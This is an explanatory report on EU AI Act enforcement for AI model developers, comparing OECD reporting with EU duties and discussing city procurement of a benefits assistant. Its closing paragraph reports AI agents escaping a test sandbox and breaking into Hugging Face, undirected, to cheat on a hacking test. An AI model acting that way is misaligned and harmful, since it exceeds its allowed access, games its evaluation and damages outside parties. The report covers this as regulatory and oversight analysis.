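The AI Office has even stronger powers over some finished products. Since the July 2026 amendments, it has supervised most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. If it suspects a breach of the rules for AI systems, it can enter the company's premises in the EU, examine its records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Its powers over models do not include such searches, so it could inspect an office in Dublin over badly labelled images but would have to investigate a missing safety test through documents, interviews and its own tests of the model.

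### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests two days later in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. One set went to some developers of the most advanced models. The AI Office asked them:

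- how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. Euractiv had previously found that many developers published summaries with little detail, or none at all.

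This is fairly strong evidence that companies neglect a duty when nobody can enforce it. The summary is one of the easiest of these documents to produce, and the Commission had supplied a template. But some of the companies may not have been late, since summaries for models released before August 2025 are not due until August 2027.

It is less clear who received the questions on safety. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese technology site, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients of the August requests. Virkkunen named no companies, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. In September, Cornelißen wrote that the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request. By mid-October both had received one about incidents with their models, according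 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the August requests that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether they count as providers and whether their models carry systemic risk. He thinks it also expects them to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply with all three chapters. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

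Mätzler's firm benefits when foreign developers worry about not having a representative, so he has a reason to stress the duty to appoint one. But he has worked with providers on these matters, and his account is consistent with what Virkkunen said about companies that had ignored informal questions.

The AI Office called its letter a "Simple request for information". Under the July 2026 rules for AI systems, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can face a fine if it answers with incorrect information. Those rules do not cover models, but Euractiv describes a similar procedure for them, in which a company that ignores the first request can receive a second one and then risks a fine for not replying. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes more simply that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request. Both accounts could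 be right if the fine depends on the second request, in which case the August letters were closer to a formal warning than to an order.

### A unit of 36 people

On the day the powers took effect, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator. That is true of its legal powers, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

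In July 2025, the experts who drafted the safety chapter supported a proposal for far more staff, with 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They praised the existing staff but complained that they were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following new developments in AI. They advised the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce but recruits actively in California and pays technical experts well above normal government salaries.

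If ten providers each released four models with systemic risk in a year, the unit would receive 40 model reports, more than one per employee. It would also have to read updates and incident reports, run its own tests and prepare cases that could withstand a court challenge, to which a large developer can assign more lawyers than the unit has employees.

In July 2026, legislators amended the Act to entitle the AI Office to "adequate resources". This does not override the budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any new posts. The amendments also let the AI Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems, but this does not cover its work on models.

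The AI Office has the Scientific Panel and a lead scientific adviser for testing, and it can hire outside evaluators. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. The AI Office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers, which the safety chapter's drafters had recommended. An engineer who tells the AI Office that a company left a failed test out of its report could save its staff months of work.

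### How much depends on the companies' own word

A more basic weakness, which a larger staff would not fix, is that the provider itself calculates how much computing power it has used, defines the levels of risk, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are acceptable. Martino Lena's complaint that nobody makes providers disclose the choices behind their safety work is partly about this.

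A company has to include at least one level of risk that its models have not reached, but it can set that level so high that the safeguards attached to it will not apply for years. The AI Office would see the company's justification and could dispute it, but to do so convincingly it would need its own tests of how dangerous the model is.

Outside evaluators provide a partial check. Signatories give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, so they can look for problems after release. The company may not take legal action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules, and it generally has to let them publish within 30 business days. However, the company chooses the evaluators using criteria it writes and publishes. It can also offer them a different model if that model is similarly safe.

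Huxiu's commentary also objects that the duties begin too late, because the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers can argue about whether a test that goes wrong and affects outsiders counts as real-world testing.

The Code goes further than the Act here. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before its release, and their frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using internally. It is doubtful whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking these commitments if the Act did not apply to the model.

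Huxiu's commentary rightly concludes that a company's review of its own conduct cannot replace legal accountability, but the EU system goes beyond self-review. Tax authorities also start from what people declare, and most people declare more or less honestly because an audit is possible and a false return is expensive. The comparison holds only if the AI Office audits often enough that companies take the possibility seriously. With 36 people, it could probably examine two or three companies thoroughly at a time.

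### The industry's case and the Commission's answer

Companies have raised several objections to the rules. When Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that it would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them.

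xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach and considered other parts harmful to innovation. Google signed everything, while warning that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm European AI. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause because the rules were unclear and the guidance was late.

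Kaplan has a point about scope, since the Act does not mention free access for outside evaluators or forecasts of future capabilities. But a voluntary code can include more than the law requires, and Meta was free to show its compliance with the Act in another way. Signing the code would have given Meta some of the certainty it said was missing.

Trade secrets are a bigger concern for the public summary of training data, which competitors can read, than for the safety documents, which go to the AI Office in confidence. This may help explain why so many developers published little.

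The European companies' complaint about late guidance was largely justified. The Code came out about three weeks before the duties began to apply, and the template for the training summary nine days before. The Commission still refused to pause the rules. It pointed out that providers would have a year before enforcement began, and said those who signed the Code would have less paperwork and more legal certainty.

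The July 2026 amendments gave the companies part of what they wanted. In them, legislators acknowledged that the burden of compliance had been "heavier than expected", mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but not those for model providers, and extended concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

By then the Commission was less inclined to reassure companies. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make them comply. Ten days later, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, Cornelißen quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall their models in extreme cases.

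## One set of evidence, two systems: comparing the OECD questions with EU duties

A developer that has written a safety framework and a model report for the AI Office already has much of the material for an OECD report. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit that researches AI risks and teaches AI safety, tried to measure this overlap in June 2026, soon after the launch of version 2.0. It compared the OECD's questions with the AI Act and the EU Code of Practice.

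In *Bridging frameworks*, an OECD article from September 2026, Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter write that 80% of the OECD questions refer to requirements covered by the EU rules, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment". They conclude that a company that has signed the EU Code can reuse much of its evidence when it reports to the OECD.

### What the percentages mean

Taken literally, "of these" makes the 58% a share of the 80%. That is about 46% of all the questions, so fewer than half would align strongly or partly with EU rules. But CeSIA may have used the phrase loosely and meant 58% of all the questions.

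The number of questions slightly favours the looser reading. Version 2.0 has 31 numbered questions, and 18 out of 31 is 58%. On the literal reading, about 25 questions would overlap with EU rules, and no whole number of questions is 58% of 25 (14 would be 56% and 15 would be 60%). This is weak evidence, because 25 out of 31 is itself closer to 81% than to 80%. If CeSIA also counted the more than 40 lettered follow-ups, either reading could work.

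CeSIA does not appear to have published its table of individual matches, which would show which reading is correct. Until it does, 46% is the safer figure to quote because it matches the sentence as written. The two readings differ by only three or four of the 31 questions.

How CeSIA judged alignment matters more. It seems to have first checked whether the EU has a rule on the same subject as an OECD question, then judged how closely the two correspond. Its criteria for "strong" and "partial" do not appear to be public either, and many questions could fit either label. For example, the OECD asks which methods a company uses to find risks. A lenient judge would call the alignment strong because the same tests are relevant to both systems, while a strict one would call it partial at best because the EU wants the results, which the OECD does not ask for. Combining strong and partial matches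 in a single figure also hides how many are strong.

*À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, a CeSIA newsletter on the Commission's plan to simplify the AI Act, opposed the delay to the rules for high-risk systems and the removal of some transparency provisions. It objected that providers would become judges in their own case, since they could exempt their systems from high-risk status without recording this in a public database. CeSIA therefore has reason to present the OECD report as a by-product of complying with the law. The OECD, which ran the article in a series about its own framework, benefits if companies believe that a report will take little extra work. Both organisations therefore have an interest in generous grading, which is another reason to want the table.

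The 80% is the share of the OECD's questions that have an EU counterpart, not the share of EU duties that a company fulfils by answering them. A company could answer every question and still have many EU duties left to fulfil.

The figure also does not apply equally to every company. A start-up that builds a customer service tool on another company's model has no safety framework or model report to reuse. Its clearest overlap is probably in labelling. According to Wilson Sonsini, certain AI systems have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI and mark the content they generate since August 2026. The OECD questions include a section on the same subject. The largest savings therefore go to frontier developers, which can also most easily afford the work.

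### Three items in both systems

The table compares how the two systems treat an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, a security measure for model weights and a governance policy. The EU column applies to a company that has signed the Code and has a model with systemic risk.

| | OECD form, version 2.0 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous-capability evaluation** | Which methods the company uses, whether dangerous capabilities trigger extra safeguards, and what evidence it needs for a release | State-of-the-art tests before release, with the results in the model report |
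| **Security for model weights** | How the company assesses and improves cybersecurity | Protection of the model and its infrastructure against theft, with safeguards set out for each level of risk |
| **Governance policy** | Who can approve a release, and how the company reviews and escalates risks | Four defined risk roles, with enough resources for each |
| **Who sees the information** | Everyone | The AI Office; the public sometimes gets a summary |
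| **If it is missing** | The report fails the OECD's completeness check | The Commission can demand it, and can fine the company for a breach of the Act |
| **If it is false** | The OECD may remove the company from its list | The Commission can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into a simulated company network, and the model succeeds in three of 20 attempts. On the OECD form, the developer can tick "Internal red teaming" and describe its release procedure without mentioning the test or its results. In its model report to the AI Office, it has to describe the results and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

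The OECD does ask one question about testing whose answer outsiders can easily check. A company that uses independent red-teaming has to state whether any national AI safety institutes take part. A journalist could ask the institute to confirm this.

On security, the OECD lets companies either tick boxes in four groups or describe their overall approach in their own words, so one general paragraph may be enough. A vague answer is easier to defend on security than on other topics, because a detailed public account of how a company protects its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them. A confidential filing is a better place for these details.

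The two systems are probably closest on governance. Under both, companies report who makes decisions, and a company could use nearly the same text for each. The EU Code goes further. According to the European Commission's October 2026 analysis, a signatory must give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and must promote a healthy "risk culture". A company whose risk officer has the authority to stop a release but no computing power to test the model could answer the OECD's question on release decisions but would not comply with the EU Code.

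The sanctions for governance failures are less certain than they appear in the table, because the four roles come from the voluntary Code, not the Act. A signatory that ignored them would probably lose the right to rely on the Code as proof of compliance, and the Commission would then have to show that the company had breached one of the Act's own duties.

### What only one side covers

The OECD questions include a section on research and investment in safety, and another on "human and global interests", such as education about AI. These follow the Hiroshima code's actions on safety research and on global problems such as climate change and health. The AI Act does not require a model provider to work on any of these problems.

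The Code comes somewhat closer on research. In the preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that work on systemic risk merits "significant investment of time and resources". This is a statement of principle and sets no amount or reporting duty.

These two sections contained eight of the 39 questions in version 1, about a fifth, so they may account for most of the 20% of questions for which CeSIA found no EU counterpart. Their questions are less useful than some of the OECD's others for judging a frontier developer, because a company can run excellent courses for schools and still release a dangerous model. The amount a company spends on safety research would be more informative, but the OECD does not ask for it.

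The EU adds requirements on how and when information reaches someone who can act on it, including deadlines tied to each release, access to models for the AI Office and outside evaluators, and fines. The deadlines make a large practical difference. A company that files its OECD report on 1 June and releases a new model on 15 June does not have to update that report until the following June, unless the OECD asks for an extra submission, but the AI Office must have the model report before the release.

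### How international approaches enter EU codes

The AI Act links the two systems in its article on codes of practice, which requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it encourages and helps with the drafting of such codes. The instruction is weak because the drafters have to consider these approaches but don't have to adopt them, and the article does not name the G7 or the OECD.

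The OECD's work could still enter EU practice through reviews of the safety chapter. The experts who led its drafting recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which would put the first one in mid-2027. If the AI Office followed this advice, the drafters could adopt the OECD's questions about agents. Signatories would then have to give the AI Office answers to questions that companies can now ignore.

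The Code offers a second possible route, as its signatories recognise that they "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same ground. A completed OECD form is unlikely to qualify, because the OECD mostly asks what a company already does rather than setting out what it should do, as a standard would. A company can answer "No" to a question about its safeguards and still complete the form correctly.

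In its notice on draft *AI Act* guidance for serious incidents with high-risk systems, the European Commission states that the EU seeks alignment with the OECD's incident monitor and common reporting framework for incidents. Neither is part of the Hiroshima process, but the example shows that the Commission is willing to build on OECD work.

The EU Code has also influenced the OECD's questions, which list it among the frameworks a company can say it uses. A company can tick this box without having signed the Code, so a careful reader would check the Commission's list of signatories.

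In *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the European think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) call the EU Code the world's first major effort to make high-level AI safety principles more concrete. The claim is fair because the OECD, which launched its first questionnaire five months before the Code, asked companies to describe their practices but did not set any. This is also why the EU had little to borrow from the OECD in 2025. The Hiroshima code was too general, and the first company reports appeared only while the Code's drafters were finishing their work.

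### A public report next to a confidential filing

An OECD report has no special status under the AI Act. It is neither a harmonised standard nor a code of practice, so filing one gives a company no presumption of compliance. A company that has not signed the EU Code, such as Meta, could submit an OECD report along with its other evidence. The AI Office would learn little from it, because the OECD does not ask which models the answers cover and, under its own rules, its staff do not verify the substance of the answers.

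The AI Office's first formal requests suggest that it wants more than published answers. In August 2026, it asked about security and outside testing, although several leading developers had publicly answered OECD questions on both subjects the year before.

An OECD report is more useful to the AI Office as a lead. For example, a developer might tick "Independent third-party red teaming" on the OECD form in June, then send the AI Office a model report in September that mentions only tests by its own staff. The difference may be innocent, because the OECD report describes the company's general practice while the model report covers one model. But the AI Office can ask the company which is right, and the company risks a fine if its reply is false or misleading.

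A false OECD report would probably not lead to such a fine on its own, because the company gave it to the OECD, not the Commission. The OECD could remove the company from its list, but both the OECD and a customer that had relied on the public report would have difficulty discovering the contradiction, because the AI Office has to keep the filing confidential. In practice, only the AI Office can compare the documents.

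Companies can prepare for this by having the same lawyers check both texts. The lawyers will catch some false statements before publication, but they will also be tempted to make the public text too vague for any later filing to contradict. Public reports would then be more accurate but less informative.

### Complement or substitute

Supporters of the OECD framework present it as an addition to the law. *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP*, a community post on the Commission's Futurium platform, argues that the framework "sits naturally alongside" the AI Act and lets organisations show more than minimum compliance. This is plausible for a frontier developer in Europe, because the company has to gather the evidence anyway and the public gets an account of its practices that the AI Office could not publish.

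The larger hope is that the framework will spread EU-style practice to countries without such a law. A Japanese company that answers the OECD's questions has to consider whether it uses outside testers and who can stop a release. If the questions match EU rules, the company becomes familiar with those rules with little extra effort, and its government could later adopt similar ones with less resistance. Bogen and colleagues also expect public reporting to help organisations agree on terms, definitions and evaluations.

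So far there is little evidence that this happens. Similar questions do not show that the EU was the source, because version 2.0 also refers to the Seoul commitments, a New Delhi commitment on testing models in different languages, and American and international risk standards. A company in Tokyo may be learning practices that frontier developers had already agreed to in Seoul. To show that the form changes behaviour, researchers would have to find companies that changed their practices because of it, for example by starting external testing because the OECD asked about it.

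Another argument for voluntary reporting is that it can adapt faster than law. The OECD added questions about agents only 15 months after it launched version 1. The OECD's *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* compares voluntary reporting to the voluntary bodies that coordinate the internet, whose frameworks gradually became common reference points. But the comparison leaves out that those bodies succeeded because networks must follow shared technical protocols to exchange data with each other. AI companies have no similar immediate reason to report in detail, since they can file a vague report and go on selling their models.

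The EU system is also less rigid than this argument implies. Signatories have to keep their safety frameworks at the state of the art, so their duties can become stricter without a new law or even a new version of the Code.

Critics worry that governments and companies will use voluntary reports as a reason not to do more. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that nothing guarantees that companies will follow non-binding guidelines. In *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, da Mota calls the current approach "piecemeal" and inadequate to the threat. He wants Canada to press for a stronger G7 reporting framework, partly because he thinks it would reduce the differences between national rules.

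Within the EU, a company cannot replace a legal duty with an OECD report, and frontier developers show no sign of trying to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Cohere have both signed the EU Code and reported to the OECD. Meta has done neither, while Mistral AI and xAI have signed all or part of the Code without filing an OECD report. None of these companies fits the pattern the critics would predict, which is filing the voluntary report while rejecting the Code.

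The danger is more realistic outside the EU. A government that does not want to regulate can join the Friends Group, encourage its companies to file, and call this its AI safety policy. The Hiroshima code permits this because it lets each jurisdiction apply the actions in its own way. It is hard to tell whether the reports cause such inaction or only provide an excuse for it. Voluntary reporting evidently did not prevent California, where several of the leading developers are based, from passing a law on frontier models in 2025, the year the first reports came out.

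The EU weakened parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but the legislators' main stated reasons were unrelated to OECD reports. In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

CeSIA's 80% figure could help the companies that those groups oppose. In the next round of simplification, an industry association could cite it to argue that developers already publish most of what the EU wants to know. Legislators who accepted this would be mistaken, because two questions on the same subject can require different information. If they dropped the model report for this reason, the developer whose model broke into the simulated network three times could tick a box on the OECD form, or file nothing, and would not have to tell anyone the result.

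## What European public bodies can do with the reports

A public authority that buys AI has far less power over a frontier developer than the AI Office does. It can't demand test results or fine a company for a false answer, and it often buys from a supplier that did not train the model. It also has its own legal duties, partly because people who need its services usually can't go elsewhere. In its report on high-risk AI, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) gives decisions about who receives public benefits as an example of a sensitive use.

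### A city buys an assistant for benefit claims

Suppose a city handles 10,000 applications for housing benefit a year. A European company offers it an assistant that reads each application, points out missing documents and suggests whether the applicant qualifies. A staff member then decides. The assistant runs on a frontier model that the company rents from an American developer.

The AI Act treats this assistant as high-risk because it lists assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits as a high-risk use. An assistant that only told residents which form to fill in would not be on the list. Cases in between are harder to classify. The Act exempts systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people, and the supplier is the first to judge whether its product qualifies. FRA wants authorities to apply this exemption narrowly so that it doesn't become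 a loophole. The city has a practical reason to agree, since an exempt product comes without most of the documents the city will need.

A city can also take on the supplier's duties by accident. If its staff started using a general office chatbot to assess claims, the city would have changed the product's purpose. It would then count as the provider of a high-risk system and would have to test and document it.

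The rules for this kind of system apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on euaiact.com. The 2024 version of the Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. A city that starts using such a system in November 2027 may therefore have much longer to comply than one that starts in January 2028. The earlier city would still need to do an impact assessment if its use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, because EU data protection law already requires one.

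### Four sources of information

The developer's OECD report is the only one of the four that the city can read before it has spoken to anyone. In version 2.0 of the form, the OECD asks for several things that a buyer can use:

- links to what the company publishes about its products' limits and unsuitable uses
- its privacy policies on users' prompts
- whether business customers can control how long it keeps their data
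- whether organisations that use its AI can report incidents to it at any time, or only in some cases

The city might learn from one of these links that the developer advises against using its models to decide on benefits, which would be a good reason to stop and question the supplier. But the developer doesn't have to say which models its answers cover, and the supplier may be using an older model. The linked pages can also change, so a careful buyer would save a copy of any page it relies on.

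The second source is the documentation that the AI Act obliges the developer to give the supplier, though the city has no right to see it. The Act also requires the supplier of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that provide its components, covering the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. The city can at least ask each bidder whether it has such an agreement with the developer. A bidder that uses the model under the developer's standard terms may find this hard to answer.

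The supplier's instructions for use are more important than either. They must state the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks, how staff can oversee it and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The results for particular groups can matter more than the average. Suppose the assistant makes a wrong suggestion in 2.4% of cases, or 240 a year. If 8,000 applicants write in the official language and 2,000 do not, the error rate could be 1.5% for the first group and 6% for the second. Each group would receive 120 wrong suggestions, but an applicant in the second would be four times as likely to get one.

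The developer's OECD report can't show whether an AI assistant gives a city's staff correct advice on housing benefit claims. The form has a box for testing in different languages and cultures, but the developer tests a general model, not its advice on that city's claims. The city would have to try the assistant on several hundred old claims and compare its suggestions with the correct decisions.

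The contract is the fourth source, and the city has the most control over it. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses for AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses turn many of the Act's requirements, such as risk management, documentation and logging, into promises to the buyer. The current edition dates from 2025, so a city should check the references in it against the 2026 amendments. For the benefits assistant, it would also be worth requiring the supplier to give notice before switching models, since a new model could make the trial results worthless.

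These clauses bind only the supplier. If the developer withdraws the model or refuses to explain a failure, the city can complain only to the supplier, which may not know why the model failed either. On several security questions in the OECD form, a company can tick a box to say that it delegates these responsibilities by contract "to model or infrastructure providers". If the supplier has filed a report and ticked this box, the city knows to ask what the developer has agreed to do.

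No outside document can also show a public body which of its own data a system can reach. *The FRIA is coming*, Kumar's analysis for a privacy professionals' association, describes teams that can name the model and the supplier but are much less certain what the system can reach once they connect it to their data. An assistant with access to the whole social services archive could draw on a child protection file when it assesses a rent subsidy. Only the city's IT department can find out whether the permissions allow that.

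### Oversight and registration

Under the Act, the city has to use the assistant according to the supplier's instructions and have it overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The supplier has to design the system so that these people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The city also has to monitor the assistant, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, report serious incidents and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide their claims.

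Oversight can easily become a formality. If staff have two minutes for each case and need a supervisor's permission to reject the assistant's suggestion, they will mostly accept it. Even if the city has trained them well, it may have nobody who can correct the assistant in practice. The developer's report can't show whether this will happen, because it depends on the city's staffing and office rules.

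Public authorities must also register. The city must check that the supplier has entered the assistant in the EU database of high-risk systems, and may not use it otherwise. It must then register its own use, with a summary of its impact assessment. For a benefits system, this part of the database is public. The city will therefore have to publish more about its use of the assistant than EU law requires the American developer to publish about its safety tests.

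Each member state decides how far its own authorities can be fined. In some countries, an official complaint or a court case may be a bigger worry for the city than a fine.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before the city first uses the assistant, it has to assess how the assistant could affect people's fundamental rights, such as equal treatment, privacy and access to social assistance. From 2 December 2027, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and some banks and insurers. The city has to update the assessment when circumstances change and report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules for AI systems.

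On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft form for the fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Office wrote it with input from FRA. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft follows the structure of the Act's list of what an assessment must contain. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited organisations to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to test the form on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to offer as an online tool.

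The table shows how much a developer's OECD report would help the city with each item on that list.

| What the city has to describe | Help from the developer's OECD report | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| How it will use the assistant to process claims | None | The benefits office |
| For how long and how often | None | The benefits office |
| Which people and groups its use is likely to affect | None | Records of past claims |
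| The specific risks of harm to them | A little: whether the developer looks for risks to vulnerable groups | The supplier's instructions and the city's own trial |
| How staff will oversee the assistant | A little: which controls the developer applies to AI agents | The supplier's instructions and the staffing plan |
| What it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain | Some: whether and where the city can report an incident to the developer | The contract and the city's complaints procedure |

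The city could complete the first three rows without knowing who made the model. For the other three, it could use the developer's report as a starting point for questions, but the report contains no finding that the city could copy into the form.

A report from the supplier would help somewhat more, but one checkbox is ambiguous. The OECD asks whether an organisation uses "Impact assessments such as personal data protection assessment and fundamental rights impact assessments". A company that has only done data protection assessments can tick this box. A buyer should ask to see the assessment itself, particularly since the Act lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's. A supplier with 40 cities as customers could prepare most of the text once, but all 40 might then submit the same text, including cities where most applicants speak a different language.

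The assessment overlaps with the one under data protection law. Under *Article 27* (euaiact.com), the city can refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or include them. A Catalan website for data protection officers, dpdenxarxa.cat, offers a combined form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. About five of its 64 pages are for describing and analysing the AI system. Much of the rest covers matters such as the legal basis for using the data, how long to keep them and how people can have mistakes corrected. The developer's answers on privacy might be of some use in this part, for example if the city needs to know whether the developer keeps applicants' data.

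Small authorities will need help with this work. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free program from the Catalan data protection authority that gives four risk indicators for each right affected. The program makes assessments easier to compare, but officials still have to judge how likely and how serious each harm is, and their judgments may differ.

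ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission in April 2025 for public consultation on the form and for guidance on how to use it. The Commission opened its consultation 19 months later and added a draft explanatory notice. The delay matters less because legislators had postponed the duty, but cities now writing tenders have to work from a draft.

### Purchasing as an incentive to report

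Public buyers could give companies a commercial reason to file reports. Bogen and colleagues suggested in January 2026 that Friends Group governments and large deployers consider how "meaningful" reports could count in a company's favour when they award contracts, choose partners or give out funding.

In their Paris declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 (2026) digital ministers said that governments have a role in "accelerating AI adoption across agencies, through AI procurement guidelines". They wanted these guidelines to support transparency, fair procurement and accountability, and thought private companies could refer to them too. Two paragraphs earlier they praised the new reporting framework, but they did not connect it to procurement. Their wording suggests that they saw procurement mainly as a way to get more agencies to use AI.

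The G7 and the OECD have worked on AI in government since at least 2024, when the OECD and UNESCO wrote a toolkit on it for the G7. The ministers' 2026 declaration mentions continuing OECD work on the "Strategic Role of Public Procurement in Public Sector AI Deployment" in a passage on energy and natural resources. It does not indicate whether this work will cover the OECD's own reporting framework. The framework would be an obvious inclusion, because the OECD runs it and advises many of the governments that could use it.

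It is unclear whether any European authority already asks bidders for an OECD report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments consider doing so, but do not name any government that has tried it.

If the city did try it, most of the pressure on developers would be indirect, because they are not the bidders. The city would have to ask each supplier to name the model it uses and link to the developer's current report. Based on the OECD's list of 30 November 2026, suppliers that build on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Cohere could provide the link, but those that build on Mistral AI's models could not, because Mistral had still not filed a report. A European city that gave points for a report would therefore put the best-known European developer at a disadvantage compared with its American competitors. At first, this would probably be awkward for officials who want to reduce their dependence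 on American technology. Mistral could solve the problem by filing, and the prospect of losing public contracts might well persuade it to.

A single city also has little influence on a company the size of OpenAI. *Gouverner avec l'IA*, a policy brief on AI in public administration by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues, recommends collective purchasing to correct the balance of power between governments and the private sector. The argument is especially convincing when the supplier is an AI developer, because 30 cities that buy together can pay for one thorough trial instead of 30 superficial ones, and the developer has more reason to answer their questions.

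### Equal treatment and unverified answers

EU procurement law limits what the city may ask for. Under the 2014 procurement directive, it must treat bidders equally and use award criteria that relate to what it is buying. According to the directive's preamble, the second requirement excludes criteria about a company's general policies. For example, a buyer can't require bidders to have a corporate environmental policy, but it can ask for a product that uses less energy.

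This is a serious problem for the OECD reports, because they contain mostly general policy. A losing bidder could argue that a report on how a developer manages risk across the whole company doesn't cover the benefits assistant. The city would have a better case if it asked for specific facts about the model inside the assistant, such as who tested it and what they found, but the OECD doesn't request these facts.

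Another difficulty is that companies from some countries can't file with the OECD, and it is uncertain whether firms in Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus can. If the city required a report from the supplier itself, it might exclude a company from another EU country, which would be a clear breach of equal treatment. Timing could be unfair too. A company that filed in June 2026 might have had nothing to show in a tender that closed in August, because the OECD's list dates its report to October.

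The city could avoid most of these problems by accepting any document with the same information. But a supplier could then write two pages for this tender and publish nothing, and the incentive to file with the OECD would largely disappear.

The other objection is that nobody has verified the answers. If the city gave ten points out of 100 for a good report, it would be rewarding good writing. Bogen and colleagues try to prevent this by including the word "meaningful" in their proposal, but someone at the city then has to judge whether a frontier developer's account of its safety testing is meaningful, and few benefits offices employ anyone who can.

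Buyers often rely on unverified statements and sue if they turn out to be false, as supporters of the idea could point out. This works for statements by the supplier, which signs the contract, but less well for the developer's, because a small software company would be foolish to guarantee that everything OpenAI has told the OECD is true. The city also cannot assume that the regulator has checked the developer's statements. In the open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, three civil society organisations were still asking the EU to develop the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results.

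Both objections count against scoring the reports, but not against using them. The city could ask every bidder which model it uses, whether the model's developer has published an OECD report and, if not, where to find the same information. It would not score the answers. It could then choose a few statements that matter for benefit claims and ask the supplier to confirm in the contract that they hold for this product. The incentive for developers would be weaker than Bogen and colleagues hope, though customers who kept having to answer "no" would at least raise it with the developer.

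### Public bodies that file reports

Public bodies can also file their own reports, and two French ones promised to do so when the OECD launched version 2.0. RATP, the Paris transport operator, has filed a report covering the second quarter of 2026. CEA, the research organisation, was not on the list at the end of November.

In version 2.0, every organisation that files, including RATP, must answer questions about who can approve the use of an AI system, who is ultimately accountable for the risks and how it uses incident reports after a system goes into service. These answers could be more useful to another public authority than anything in a frontier developer's report, because a city deciding who should be able to switch off its benefits assistant has more in common with a transport operator like RATP than with OpenAI.

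A report like this is less useful to the public the body serves. The OECD doesn't ask organisations to list the AI systems they use, so RATP could answer every question without telling passengers where they might encounter one. Passengers are more likely to find out about high-risk systems from the EU database, where public authorities have to register each use separately.

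## The agent incidents of 2026 as a test of both systems

Under both the Hiroshima code and EU law, developers are supposed to tell others when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed them to do this, and they did it mainly to cheat on the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market, also took part.

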